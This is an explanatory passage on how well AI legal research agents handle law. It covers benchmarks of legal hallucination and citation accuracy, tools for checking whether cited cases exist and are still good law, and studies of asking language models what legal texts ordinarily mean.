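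Later in November, OpenAI announced a score of 53.8% for Astra for Law, a version of its GPT-6.2 Astra model with a legal search index and instructions for weighing authorities. The general-purpose GPT-6 Astra had scored 39.42% on the leaderboard. In *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence*, OpenAI reports that the product had scored about 46% less than two months earlier, and that the company had since improved the product's legal reasoning and expanded the index by over a third. These are the company's own claims, and they do not show how much of the gain came from better search, because OpenAI changed several things at once.

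### Legal errors behind correct answers

Legal Research Bench grades final answers, so an agent can pass even if its reasoning was poor. In *LexAgentHallu*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined whole runs, including the reasoning and tool results, on 3,414 problems in Chinese law. They listed 27 kinds of hallucination. Nineteen are errors about the law, such as inventing a statute, misapplying a real source or leaving out an exception. The other eight are errors in how the agent worked, such as reaching a conclusion too early or misreading a tool's output.

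An AI judge looked for these errors in the work of 18 agents. The best agent was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in ReAct, a framework that alternates between reasoning and using tools. It still hallucinated at least once in 89.0% of its runs. On questions with a definite answer, an average of 68% of the runs that got the answer right contained at least one legal error, and 37% contained at least one working error.

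Changing the framework affected how often GPT-5.4 made working errors but had little effect on how often it made legal errors. It made working errors in 46% of runs in a framework designed for legal research, and in 67% in one that plans all the steps first. It made legal errors in about 90% of runs in both.

These rates are high partly because Zhou and colleagues kept a question with a fixed answer only if six other models had each failed it on all four attempts, and then counted a run as hallucinated if it contained any error. The rates are therefore not estimates for everyday questions. Precedent also has a different role in Chinese law, and Zhou and colleagues note that their list may miss errors that matter in common-law countries, such as confusing binding and persuasive decisions.

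An agent that reaches a correct answer through a legal error may get the next question wrong. Suppose it tells the Virginia hauler to keep paying, and its only reason is that the lease calls the payments unconditional. The advice is right, but the statute would require payment even without that clause. If the hauler's next finance lease lacked the clause, the agent would wrongly conclude that the hauler could stop paying.

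### More cases, more citations to check

Li, Xie and colleagues (*LegalCiteTrust*, 2026) tested whether better search makes citations more reliable. They had AI systems write long research reports for 72 tasks in Chinese law and scored each citation on whether the source exists, whether the report describes it faithfully, and whether it supports the claim. They multiplied the three scores, so a citation that fails completely on any one of them gets zero, and averaged the results across each report's citations to get its "trust" score. A separate "support" score measures how much legal authority the report supplies, regardless of whether it uses that authority correctly.

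In one experiment, the researchers gave the same Qwen model different search tools:

| Search tools | Support | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.315 | 0.774 |
| Statutes | 0.343 | 0.795 |
| Statutes and cases | 0.486 | 0.743 |
| Statutes, cases and the web | 0.420 | 0.744 |

With case search, the number of cases cited across the 72 reports rose from four to 146. The reports had much more legal support, but their citations were slightly less trustworthy than without search. The drop is small, comes from one model, and may be due to chance. Still, access to real cases did not make the average citation more reliable, and questions that depend on precedent, such as the shopping agent question, cannot be answered without cases.

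Li and colleagues then had a model revise the reports written with statute and case search. When the model received feedback only on which citations did not exist, the trust score rose from 0.743 to 0.813. When the feedback also covered citations that misdescribed their source or did not support the claim, the score rose to 0.888. After this second revision, the reports scored 0.422 for legal support, lower than before but still higher than the reports written without search.

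### Legal work from supplied documents

On 6 May 2026, the legal AI company Harvey published a benchmark for longer assignments. It has more than 1,200 tasks in 24 practice areas and more than 75,000 grading criteria, according to LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB, an Open-Source Long-Horizon Benchmark* (2026). The agent typically works from a set of documents, for example reviewing a company's contracts before a merger, so the benchmark tests careful reading and drafting more than the ability to find the law.

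Two testing companies have scored models on Harvey's 120 private tasks. Gemini 4 Argon led Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) on 19 November. It met 96.30% of the individual criteria but fully completed 27.08% of the tasks. Astra for Law led Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* with 20.8%. That version gives no credit for a task if the work contains a false claim that would mislead a reader on a substantive point. The two versions use different judges and scoring rules, so their results are not comparable.

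The penalty for false claims can lower a score sharply. In Artificial Analysis's results, Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria and Astra for Law met 94.4%. But Muse Spark 1.3 averaged 1.68 seriously misleading claims per task, compared with 0.03 for Astra for Law, and Muse Spark's final score was only 8.9%. Legal Research Bench has no such penalty, so some of the long answers that passed it may contain similar errors.

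### Only questions that attorneys can agree on

The main limit of Legal Research Bench as a test of how agents handle doubt about the law is that the attorneys included a question only if its correct answer was objective enough for attorneys to agree on. All-or-nothing grading needs such answers, but Drozdov and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement excludes work involving judgement under uncertainty. The benchmark therefore mostly measures how well agents resolve doubt on questions where attorneys can agree on the answer.

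The question set may still include some open questions, because attorneys can agree that courts are divided. That is presumably the answer to some of the 27 questions on agreement and disagreement among courts, the type on which the models did worst. But 27 questions are too few to show how agents handle open questions in general.

The scores also do not measure whether an agent's confidence fits the evidence. Drozdov and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether agents admit uncertainty, ask for clarification or defer to a person when they should. Attorneys grading the same answers sometimes disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion, which matters for how confident an agent should be.

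In July 2026, the attorneys would probably have had to leave out the question of whether Perplexity "accesses" Amazon's site, because the appeals judges had not yet ruled. From August, they could include it for California, with a date attached. For New York, they could include it only if they agreed that the correct answer is that no controlling court has decided.

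## Checking whether citations are real and support the claim

A citation can be wrong in several ways, and no single check finds them all. After drafting an answer, an agent can run six checks on each case it cites, or have a separate program run them. The table lists the checks roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Check | What it needs | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| The case exists | A database that covers the court and the year | Everything about what the case decided |
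| The name matches the volume and page | The database's entry for that volume and page | Whether the case is relevant |
| The page number is right | A copy of the opinion with the printed page numbers | Whether the wording is exact |
| The quotation is exact | The full text of the opinion | Whose view the words express |
| The case supports the claim | A reader who understands the whole opinion | Whether the ruling still stands |
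| The case is still good law | Every later decision or statute that affects it | Whether some other case controls the question |

Checking whether a case exists can go wrong even in Westlaw or LexisNexis. When Judge Castel sanctioned the lawyers in *Mata*, he attached a copy of the invented *Varghese* opinion to his sanctions opinion. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that both services loaded the full text of *Varghese*, with links to the other invented cases it cited. Within days they replaced the text with an image and added disclaimers. Both services have also sometimes linked an invented case to the real case at the same volume and page, so a working link does not prove that the named case exists.

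An exact quotation can mislead if the words aren't the court's own. Filevine, a legal software company, ran its new citation checker on briefs in which judges had already found problems. Legaltech Monitor (2026) describes one that claimed the Eleventh Circuit had ruled against "100% healed" policies, which bar employees from returning to work until they have fully recovered. The phrase appears in the opinion, but only in the plaintiff's request to return to full duty. Small misquotations can matter too. Another brief quoted a time limit in a federal mortgage statute as running from the "first" occurrence of a violation. The word "first" isn't in the statute, but the lawyer relied on it to argue that two years of claims were too late.

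Filevine's tool flagged 38.2% of the 2,073 citations in 68 such filings, and rated 8.4% as severe problems. The company says the tool caught the defects the courts had identified. Legaltech Monitor gives no figure for false alarms, so the 38.2% may include citations that had no errors.

### The LePhantomCite benchmark

Liu and colleagues' experiment with eight ChatGPT models showed that newer ones still invent cases. They also tested whether AI can catch bad citations. Their benchmark, LePhantomCite, covers every check in the table except whether a case is still good law.

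The dataset has 1,300 short excerpts. The researchers took 1,000 of them from briefs filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT, and put errors into half. They invented citations, swapped case names, changed page numbers, replaced a word or two of a quotation with synonyms, and altered holdings. The other 300 are statements of holdings that 2023 models generated and the researchers had checked by hand. In total, 1,107 of the 4,499 citations are bad.

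The researchers gave five models tools for searching CourtListener and the web, opening opinions, and searching within them. After each step, each model updated a written record of what it had confirmed and what it still had to check. Each model had up to 30 steps per excerpt, and a typical excerpt contained two case citations.

Recall is the share of errors that a checker finds, and precision is the share of its warnings that are correct. A checker that flags every citation has perfect recall but poor precision. If it flags only the most obvious fake, its precision may be perfect, but it will miss nearly all the other errors.

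GPT-5's recall was 84.4% with tools and 58.2% without them. Its precision with tools was 40.8%, so about six in ten of its warnings were wrong. Liu and colleagues also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's agent program, running Opus 4.8. Its precision was much higher, at 76.1%, but its recall was 62.8%, so it missed more than a third of the errors. GPT-5's false alarms may be a smaller problem than these missed errors for an agent that can easily reread a flagged case before acting.

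The type of error made a large difference:

| Type of error | Number in the benchmark | GPT-5 recall | Gemini 2.5 Flash recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 158 | 100% | 100% |
| Name does not match | 189 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong page | 177 | 52.8% | 18.9% |
| Altered quotation | 167 | 95.2% | 78.6% |
| Misstated holding | 416 | 83.2% | 60.3% |

The perfect scores on non-existent citations probably overstate how well these agents would catch citations invented by a chatbot. To make sure that their citations were false, Liu and colleagues cited series of law reports that do not exist, such as a fourth series of the *California Reporter*. A model may recognise such a citation as fake without looking it up. But chatbots tend to invent citations with real series and plausible numbers, as in *Mata*.

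Claude Code caught 66.4% of the misstated holdings and 71.7% of the altered quotations. The result for misstated holdings also needs care, because about 258 of the 416 come from the 300 excerpts based on the 2023 models' answers. A checker that distrusted all of those answers would get a high recall on misstated holdings without reading any opinions.

About 37% of GPT-5's misses occurred because it ran out of steps. It often wasted steps, looking up the same citation more than once in about 40% of excerpts. Another 31% of misses were reliability failures, such as stopping before it had checked every citation. Neither problem involved legal understanding, and both would probably be worse in a full brief. The longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000 citations.

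The agents also found more than ten typing errors that people had made in the original briefs, including a misspelling of the famous Supreme Court case *Plyler v. Doe* and a citation to volume 216 instead of volume 276. A checker is right to flag these errors, but they don't suggest that anyone invented a case.

### Real cases that the database lacks

Of the 27,949 distinct citations in the briefs that Liu and colleagues collected, CourtListener could not find 2,854, or about 10%. Most of these used Westlaw or LexisNexis reference numbers, which the publishers assign to decisions in their own databases, so CourtListener may hold the same decision without that number.

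The test excerpts contained 132 genuine citations that searches on CourtListener did not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false, GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, and Claude Code flagged about 11%. Gemini often treated an empty result as proof that a citation was invented, while the better agents checked other sources. GPT-5 confirmed 40 citations this way and correctly left 33 undecided because the evidence was inconclusive.

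In one run, GPT-5 looked up *Walters v. Benedict College*, a 2006 decision with a Westlaw number, and found nothing. It then searched the web and found a later federal court document that cited the case with the same number. GPT-5 correctly took this as confirmation, but the same method could have led it to accept *Berg v. Knox County*, a nonexistent case that a litigant cited in their own briefing. Claude Code tried to find the *Walters* opinion under another reference. Finding it would confirm what the case says, but not that the Westlaw number is correct.

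Page numbers are harder to confirm. The official page breaks of many opinions are available only on Westlaw and LexisNexis, and 19.9% of the opinions the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. This largely explains the low recall for wrong pages. A wrong page in the right case is usually a minor problem for an agent deciding what to do, though it makes the supporting passage harder to find.

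These gaps result from limited access to case law as well as from the limits of the models. US court opinions are in the public domain, but the federal courts' system, PACER, charges by the page, and commercial services can charge up to $100 for a search. In Canada, the non-profit CanLII provides free access to judgments from all the country's courts, with generally complete coverage since 2001, so a Canadian tribunal could reasonably say that checking whether a case exists takes only a simple search. In April 2026 Free Law Project, the non-profit that runs CourtListener, announced that it was scanning millions of pages of published law reports to fill the gaps.

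### Whether the opinion supports the claim

Once a checker has the opinion, it still has to determine whether the opinion supports the claim. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested this step separately by giving seven models the full text of each decision and asking whether it supported a claim, contradicted it or did neither. The test used 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court and 3,396 short claims about them, which a language model had written in the style of real briefs.

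The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97% of the time, though it may have had an advantage because the researchers also used it to build the dataset. Overall, the seven models wrongly accepted as supported 4.3% of the claims that the opinion contradicted and 15.4% of the claims that were absent from it. The error rate for absent claims ranged from 3.7% for Gemini 3 Flash to 48.8% for Llama 3.3 70B.

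Showing that a claim is absent from an opinion is harder than showing that the opinion contradicts it, because the reader has to rule out every sentence instead of pointing to one. Models can also supply the missing information from memory. In one example, the opinion mentioned a violation of section 600(2)(a) of New York's traffic law, and the claim described the case as one about leaving the scene of an accident with injuries. Several models marked the claim as supported because the section covers that offense. A lawyer might not object to the description, since it is accurate, but the models had not found it in the opinion.

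The same habit is dangerous for questions of interpretation. The models were worst at recognising when a source neither supports nor contradicts a claim, as is the case with *Power Ventures* and the claim that an agent's maker "accesses" a site.

They also had trouble with claims that credited the majority's holding to a dissent, or the reverse. On average, they identified 86% of these as false, compared with 96% of the claims that stated the opposite of the case's actual outcome.

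### Whether the case is still good law

CourtListener does not show whether a case is still good law. Lawyers check this with a citator, a service that lists the later decisions citing a case and shows how each one treated it. The main US citators are Shepard's on LexisNexis, KeyCite on Westlaw and BCite on Bloomberg Law. Their editors read the later decisions and assign labels such as "overruled", "criticized" or "distinguished". "Distinguished" means the later court found the earlier case different enough not to apply.

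The services summarise these labels as coloured signals. Thomson Reuters' *What is a citator?* explains that, besides the red flag, KeyCite uses a yellow flag for cases that later courts have treated negatively but not reversed or overruled. LexisNexis (2025) describes an "At Risk" signal for a less visible problem, where no court has overruled the case itself but it relies on another case for a point of law that a court has since rejected.

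Citators make many mistakes. In 2018 Paul Hellyer, a law librarian, compared how Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite labelled later treatments of 73 Ninth Circuit decisions from January 1984. Filevine's *Open Letter to Users of Westlaw and LexisNexis* (2026) summarises his method. He collected 357 treatments that at least one citator had labelled negative, then read the opinions himself. Only 53 were labelled negative by all three citators, and only 40 were given the same type of negative label. By Hellyer's count, Shepard's missed or mislabelled 33%, KeyCite 38% and BCite 72%.

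Hellyer looked only at treatments that at least one citator had called negative, and he counted a wrong label, such as "distinguished" for "criticized", as a failure. These percentages are therefore not the chance that a given flag is wrong. But some errors were serious. According to a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss each other's work, his sample included four cases that the Supreme Court later overruled. Each citator mislabelled at least one of them, and one mislabelled three.

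The study is eight years old, and the services may have improved. LexisNexis, which sells Shepard's, says that Shepard's and KeyCite now identify reversed or overruled cases at nearly identical rates, but that does not show how many such cases both miss. Filevine, which sells a rival citator, tested the services on a single case, *Freedom Mortgage Corp. v. Engel*. Westlaw listed 28 reported opinions that had treated it negatively and LexisNexis listed 13, with an overlap of about 41%. If that is the percentage of all the listed opinions that appeared on both lists, the lists had about 12 in common, and a lawyer using only LexisNexis would have missed about 16.

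Citators also give false warnings. According to JD Supra, in *United States v. Medina-Luna*, Westlaw had wrongly marked a precedent as partly overruled. The Ninth Circuit said the lawyer was still responsible for checking, even though the court itself had added a mistaken note.

Language models could make this check cheaper, but they are not yet a clear improvement. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested four models on 239 treatments from Hellyer's data, giving them the paragraphs in which the later court discussed the earlier case. Gemini 2.5 Flash put 79.1% of the treatments in the correct one of five broad categories. With more detailed labels, GPT-5-mini scored highest, at 67.7%. Gemini recognised 21 of the 30 treatments in the most important category, which covers cases that a court has overruled or otherwise invalidated. These were 2025 models, and they had an easier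 task than a real citator, which has to find the paragraphs first.

Free Law Project wants to build a free citator this way. In its early tests, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet had both recall above 90% and an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, above 80% (Free Law Project, 2025). This means at least two-thirds of its warnings were right. Free Law Project planned to launch the citator in 2026, according to *Our 2025 Director's Letter*.

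### A constructed example: 100 citations

In this made-up example, a fairly good checker reviews a long brief with 100 citations, five of which are bad. It catches 80% of the bad citations and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5 bad citations | 4 | 1 |
| 95 good citations | 9.5 | 85.5 |

On average, the checker raises 13.5 alarms, of which 4 are true and 9.5 are false, so its precision is about 30%. Someone who reads the flagged cases will find nothing wrong with most of them and may start to dismiss the warnings. The checker is still useful because it shows which citations are more likely to be bad. Each citation had a 5% chance of being bad before the check. Afterward, the chance is about 30% for a flagged citation and about 1.2% for an unflagged one.

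Even after someone fixes every flagged error, a brief that had five bad citations is much less likely to be clean than the checker's 80% catch rate suggests. If the checker misses errors independently, its chance of catching all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If its misses cluster, it is more likely to catch all five, but also more likely to miss several at once.

Precision also depends on how many citations are bad. If 25 of the 100 citations were bad, the same checker would raise 20 true alarms and 7.5 false ones, a precision of about 73%. Roughly a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite are bad, so GPT-5's precision of 40.8% would probably be lower on a careful lawyer's brief, which would have fewer bad citations.

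Extra rounds of AI review, like those the lawyer in *Flycatcher* claimed to have run, help only if each round catches errors that the others miss. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz suggest having several models vote. But a simple majority vote of their seven models would have misjudged 4.65% of the claims, the share that at least four models got wrong, while the best model alone misjudged about 3%. Only eight of the 3,396 claims were misjudged by all seven models. Having a person read the opinion whenever any model flags a claim would therefore let very few errors through, but it would also raise more false alarms.

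### The controlling case that nobody found

All six checks start from a citation already in the answer, so they can't detect a controlling case that the research missed. An answer can therefore be wrong about the law even if every citation in it passes.

Suppose that in September 2026 the shopping agent's maker asks an AI research tool whether it violates the CFAA when only the user's browser contacts Amazon. The answer cites *Van Buren*, the second *hiQ* opinion and *Power Ventures*. All three cases exist and are still good law, the pages and quotations are right, and the answer describes each holding accurately. The tool then concludes that the agent's maker is probably breaking the law, because Power Ventures did so by continuing after a cease-and-desist letter. That conclusion is probably wrong in California because of the Ninth Circuit's August opinion, which the answer doesn't mention.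 The mistaken step from *Power Ventures* to the new facts has no citation to check.

Tests such as Legal Research Bench can catch omissions because attorneys have already done the research and listed what a correct answer must include, but an agent with a new question has no such list.

A citator can help if the agent uses it to find later decisions as well as to check whether a case is still good law. The August opinion discusses *Power Ventures*, so it should appear among the later decisions that cite that case. But the opinion did not overrule *Power Ventures*, so an agent that looks only for a red flag will stop too soon. The agent has to open the later decisions and read how they treat the point in question.

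That search fails if the controlling decision never cites the cases the agent started from. To address this, Filevine's citator also looks for opinions with similar reasoning, whether or not they cite each other. According to Legaltech Monitor, this could match a 1985 decision with a 2005 one that contradicts it without mentioning it. But the citator does not yet search statutes or regulations. If Congress amended the CFAA to define "access", the tool could find every relevant opinion and still miss the amendment that answered the question.

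## Asking a model what a legal text means

Legal research sometimes turns up no controlling decision, as would have happened before August 2026 to an agent researching whether its maker "accesses" a shopping site. The agent then has to judge for itself what the words of the statute or contract mean. Some legal scholars and at least one federal appeals judge think a language model's answers to such questions are useful evidence. But in most experiments so far, rewording the question has often changed the answer.

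### Ordinary meaning and how judges look for it

American judges usually start with a text's ordinary meaning, which is what an ordinary speaker of the language would understand by it. They make an exception for words that clearly have a technical sense, and they look for the meaning the words had when lawmakers or the parties adopted them.

Judges mostly rely on their own sense of the language, hypothetical examples and dictionaries. They occasionally also use text collections or surveys, according to *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025). A researcher can search a large collection of real writing, called a corpus, to see how people use a word, or survey ordinary people by describing a situation and asking whether the word covers it. Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested from the bench that the most useful method would probably be to poll 100 ordinary speakers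 of English.

In an insurance case, Judge Kevin Newsom (2024) of the Eleventh Circuit found that dictionaries gave no single test for what counts as "landscaping". James Snell, a landscaper in Alabama, had sunk a trampoline into a family's backyard. A girl later hurt herself on it, and her father sued. Snell's insurer refused to defend him because his policy covered only injuries arising from landscaping. A definition limited to natural improvements would exclude walkways, and one limited to improving how land looks would exclude regrading a yard to keep water out of the basement, which Newsom had done himself and considered landscaping.

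Newsom did not think the other methods would help much. Judges have neither the time nor the money to run surveys, and critics complain that the people who compile text collections have too much discretion over what goes in.

### The case for using a model

*Generative Interpretation* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2024) proposed using language models to estimate what contracts mean. Arbel and Hoffman took well-known court decisions, found the agreements behind them and put the disputed terms to models. Their opening example, recounted in Telman's *Will Artificial Intelligence Make Contract Interpretation Easier*, is a dispute from Hurricane Katrina over whether a policy that excluded damage from "floods" also excluded flooding from breached levees. They concluded that models can help a court find the ordinary meaning of a term in context, measure how ambiguous it is and fill gaps in an agreement. They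 argued that their method could become "the new workhorse of contractual interpretation", and claimed only that it had to be harder to misuse than the alternatives, not that it had to be perfectly accurate.

Newsom took up the idea in *Snell*. He had a clerk ask ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". It answered that the word refers to altering the visible features of land for aesthetic or practical purposes, and listed paths, fences and water features among the examples. This matched Newsom's own sense of the word. The clerk then asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping, and ChatGPT answered yes. Google's Bard gave a similar definition, but answered that whether the trampoline counted was a matter of opinion and depended on how broadly one defines the word.

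Newsom thought models had several advantages. They are trained on an enormous range of writing, from novels to comment threads, so they should reflect how ordinary people use words. They can use context to distinguish a "bat" that is an animal from one that is sports equipment, and they are cheap to use. A judge can also publish the questions put to a model and its answers, whereas judges rarely explain why they chose one dictionary definition over another.

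The first of these arguments is the most important, and the answers in *Snell* give some reason to doubt it. Snell's brief had quoted Wikipedia's definition of landscaping, "any activity that modifies the visible features of an area of land", and both models used nearly the same phrase. They may have been repeating reference works from their training data rather than drawing on thousands of everyday uses of the word. Purushothama and colleagues think this is likely in general, and that a model's answer about meaning depends more on what people have written about words than on how people use them. If so, a judge who consults a dictionary and then a model may be counting the same evidence twice.

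### Thirty answers about "physically restrained"

Newsom tried again a few months later in *United States v. Deleon*. Deleon had pointed a gun at a cashier during a robbery. The federal sentencing guidelines call for a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" someone, and Newsom knew of no reputable dictionary that defined the whole phrase. A judge can look up each word and combine the definitions, but this doesn't work for phrases such as "white noise".

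Newsom's concurrence in *Deleon* says he asked Claude the same question twice and was worried when the answers differed slightly. He then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained" ten times each, in a new chat each time. The 30 answers varied in length and examples, but by his reading they all described tangible force, applied either by touching the person or with an object. He took the small variations as a good sign, because members of the public would also give slightly different definitions with a common core.

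However, 30 answers from three models are not like answers from 30 people, because asking a model again mostly shows how much randomness its settings allow. Newsom also used the same wording every time, so his experiment could not show whether different wording would have produced a different core.

He also did not ask the models whether pointing a gun at someone counts as physical restraint. He thought that models, like dictionaries, should explain how people use a word, not apply it to the facts of a case. In *Snell*, he suspected that asking directly about the trampoline had been a mistake. But an agent has to apply the word to its own situation, and a definition may not be enough. One of Claude's ten answers listed "blocking their path" as a form of physical restraint. Two other appeals courts had applied the guideline to robbers who used guns and also blocked a victim's path or the bank's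 doors, without touching anyone. That answer could support those rulings, but a definition that requires touch or a device would not.

Newsom also acknowledged that models can make things up, though he thought this less of a danger with general questions about meaning. Their training text leaves out speech that never reaches the internet, so it may underrepresent poorer and rural communities. It may also miss regional meanings. In parts of the United States a "toboggan" is a knitted cap, but ChatGPT mentioned only the sled. He didn't know whether a model could be limited to the usage of a particular period, as a judge reading an old statute would need. He wanted judges to try several prompts and models, report all the results, and treat them as one piece of evidence alongside the traditional tools.

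### Changing the question

*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) criticises this approach on two grounds, which Purushothama and colleagues summarise as a reliability gap and an epistemic gap. The reliability gap is that a model may fail to give consistent answers. The epistemic gap is that, even if the answers are consistent, nobody has shown that they measure what people understand by the words.

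Purushothama and colleagues describe two earlier studies that tested the first objection. In one, Waldon and colleagues easily got the opposite answer by slightly editing Newsom's questions from *Snell* and *Deleon*. A determined lawyer could do the same, but the study doesn't show how often an honest user would get a different answer by accident, because the researchers were looking for wordings that would change the answer and tried only two scenarios.

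Jonathan Choi's test comes closer to measuring the effect of accidental differences in wording. He took five contract scenarios from Arbel and Hoffman and had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each, up from 20 in the earlier work. He then measured the probability a model gave to one answer relative to the other. If the model's interpretation of the contract were stable, this figure would barely change between paraphrases. Choi found that it changed considerably across models, training methods, and ways of extracting the answers. Some paraphrases changed the wording substantially, though, and a few may have changed the meaning enough to justify a different answer. Five scenarios are also too few to show how common the problem is.

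### 138 insurance claims in nine phrasings

Purushothama and colleagues designed their experiment to avoid both problems. They used 138 short scenarios based on real insurance policies and wrote the variations by hand to keep the content of the question the same. In one scenario, Steve's car insurance covers accessories "while in or on the car", and an accident damages his GPS device while it is in the car. The question is whether he is covered, considering only how ordinary speakers would understand "accessory".

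The researchers gave each scenario to 15 models and asked about it in nine ways. They asked whether the person was covered, "yes or no", then "no or yes", and whether the person was *not* covered. They also asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement that the person was covered, and with a statement that the person was not. They then offered the two answers as options A and B, and swapped them. They recorded the probability each model gave to each answer.

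They could also compare the models with people, because an earlier study by Waldon and colleagues had shown the same scenarios to more than 1,300 native English speakers in the United States and collected about 30 judgments per scenario. A majority thought the person was covered in 84 of the 138 scenarios, so always answering "covered" would match the majority 61% of the time.

With 15 models and 138 scenarios, there were 2,070 pairs of model and scenario. In only nine of them did the model give the same judgment under all nine phrasings. The results for a few of the models show why that number needs some interpretation:

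| Model | Scenarios judged "covered" with the plain yes-or-no question | Scenarios with the same judgment in at least 7 of 9 phrasings | Match with the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 77 | 125 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, instruction-tuned | 59 | 80 | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0 | 93 | 67% |
| OLMo 2 7B, instruction-tuned | 53 | 30 | 64% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instruction-tuned | 138 | 0 | 38% |

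The last column uses the phrasing that best fitted the human answers for each model, and a cutoff that the researchers set after seeing those answers. For example, they could count GPT-4's answer as "covered" even when the model did not favour "covered". A user reading the model's answer would not have the benefit of these adjustments, so 83% is a generous figure.

Requiring agreement across all nine phrasings is a harsh test. Purushothama and colleagues acknowledge that "Do you disagree with the statement that John is not covered?" confuses people too. The people in the earlier study did not have to answer that question. A small model that answers "yes" to everything will also contradict itself, because "yes" means "covered" in some phrasings and "not covered" in others. GPT-4 gave the same judgment under all nine phrasings in only five scenarios, but it did so under at least seven phrasings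 in 91% of all scenarios.

Difficult phrasings explain only part of the disagreement. Four of the nine phrasings produced two-thirds of the out-of-line judgments, but when the researchers left those four out, the other five still produced a unanimous judgment only 33% of the time. Some of the shifts were very large. For example, when Llama 3.3 70B had to agree or disagree that the person was *not* covered, instead of that the person was covered, the share of scenarios it judged as covered changed by 46 percentage points.

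Even consistent answers would not show that a model is reliable. When asked the plain question, the 8B Llama model found no coverage in any of the 138 scenarios. Yet its judgments stayed the same across phrasings more often than those of the 70B model, which matched people's judgments better. Six of the 15 models, which Purushothama and colleagues compare to stopped clocks, gave the same answer to at least 92% of the scenarios when asked the plain question.

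Even GPT-4 sometimes confidently disagreed with people. In one scenario, a sculptor fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks and the paint damages her walls. Her insurance policy covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered", but only 17% of people agreed.

Whether 83% is good enough depends on what the model replaces. Purushothama and colleagues argue that a tool that is wrong about one time in six defeats its purpose. Martínez got similar figures using different questions, drawn from decided US cases, but was more positive. GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78% of his questions, and on 83% of those where laypeople had a clear majority view. He noted that judges and lawyers often disagree with laypeople too, and concluded that models can track the public's view at least as well as courts do. Judges who would otherwise rely on their own intuition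 might therefore learn something from a model. But an agent may have no evidence other than the model's answers, and neither study shows that an agent could tell which answers were wrong.

### Results with newer models

Most of the 15 models were small, and the newest were already well behind the leading products of 2026. Newsom and others had argued that models understand ordinary usage because they train on so much text, so Purushothama and colleagues deliberately chose mostly models that had received little further training. Their results are good evidence against that argument, but weaker evidence about a current model that reasons at length before answering. The scenarios also cover only insurance, and some models may have seen them in training, since they had been public since 2023.

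Petersen and colleagues ran a follow-up with GPT-5, using fewer phrasings and collecting new human answers to similar scenarios. According to Purushothama and colleagues, GPT-5 was relatively robust to rewording when it reasoned before answering, but its judgments still did not correlate well with people's. Models may therefore be becoming consistent across phrasings faster than they are coming to match human judgments. This would make their errors harder to notice, because an agent that rephrased its question as a check would keep getting the same answer even if ordinary speakers would disagree with it.

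Reasoning models can still give unstable answers to some legal questions. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme gave commercial reasoning models summaries of real cases and asked which side should win. The same model sometimes gave different answers to an identical prompt. Choosing a winner means weighing every issue in a case, so this is harder than deciding whether a GPS device is an accessory.

Arbel and Hoffman's case studies are also getting old. In the American Arbitration Association's *How AI Is Changing Contract Law with Dave Hoffman*, Hoffman described 2023 and 2024, when they wrote the article, as "many generations ago". Newer models could strengthen or weaken their case, but finding out requires testing those models' answers against people's.

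### Ordinary speakers, the correct reading and the court's decision

"Does this text cover what I am about to do?" can mean three different things. It can ask how ordinary speakers would understand the words, what the correct legal reading is, or what a court will decide. *Deleon* shows how far apart the answers can be:

| What the model is predicting | Does pointing a gun at a cashier "physically restrain" him? | How to check the prediction |
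|---|---|---|
| How ordinary speakers understand the phrase | Probably not, if the 30 definitions are right | Survey people |
| The correct legal reading | Disputed among the appeals courts | Weigh the legal arguments |
| What the Eleventh Circuit will decide | Yes | Read its earlier decisions |

The Eleventh Circuit had held in 1994 and 2013 that a robber who uses a gun to stop someone leaving has physically restrained that person. Those decisions were binding, so the judges upheld Deleon's longer sentence. Newsom agreed that they had to, but he thought both decisions were wrong. In a separate opinion, Rosenbaum (2024) also called for the full court to reconsider them. She counted five other appeals courts that require something more physical than a pointed gun and four that, like the Eleventh Circuit, do not. The Third Circuit weighs five factors.

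An agent that asked only about ordinary meaning could have received an accurate answer and still predicted the wrong result, because the result depended on two precedents it had not asked about.

The problem in *Snell* was different, because the models were asked only about the word "landscaping" and nobody had shown them the insurance application that decided the case. ChatGPT classified installing the trampoline as landscaping, while the trial judge had ruled that it was not. Branch (2024), in *James Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company*, explained for the appeals court that the judges did not need to decide that question. Snell had answered "No" on the application when asked whether he built or installed recreational equipment. Alabama law treats the application as part of the policy, so he would have lost even if "landscaping" was ambiguous and the court read it in his favour.

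Tests of one kind of prediction are therefore weak evidence about the others. The insurance experiment measures only how well models match ordinary speakers, and its prompts limited the models to that question. Purushothama and colleagues note that a judge might resolve the same dispute differently.

If a court rules the same way in most cases of a certain kind, a model can score well on tests that use those decisions by always predicting that result. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner* (2026) examined GPT 5.4 on a small set of free-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The model went through the four steps of the court's legal test in roughly 90% to 100% of cases, even when the prompt did not describe them. But its accuracy reflected the more common outcome in the cases, not a sound application of the test. Such a model would be little help to an agent whose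 situation is unusual, even if the model's reasoning looked orderly.

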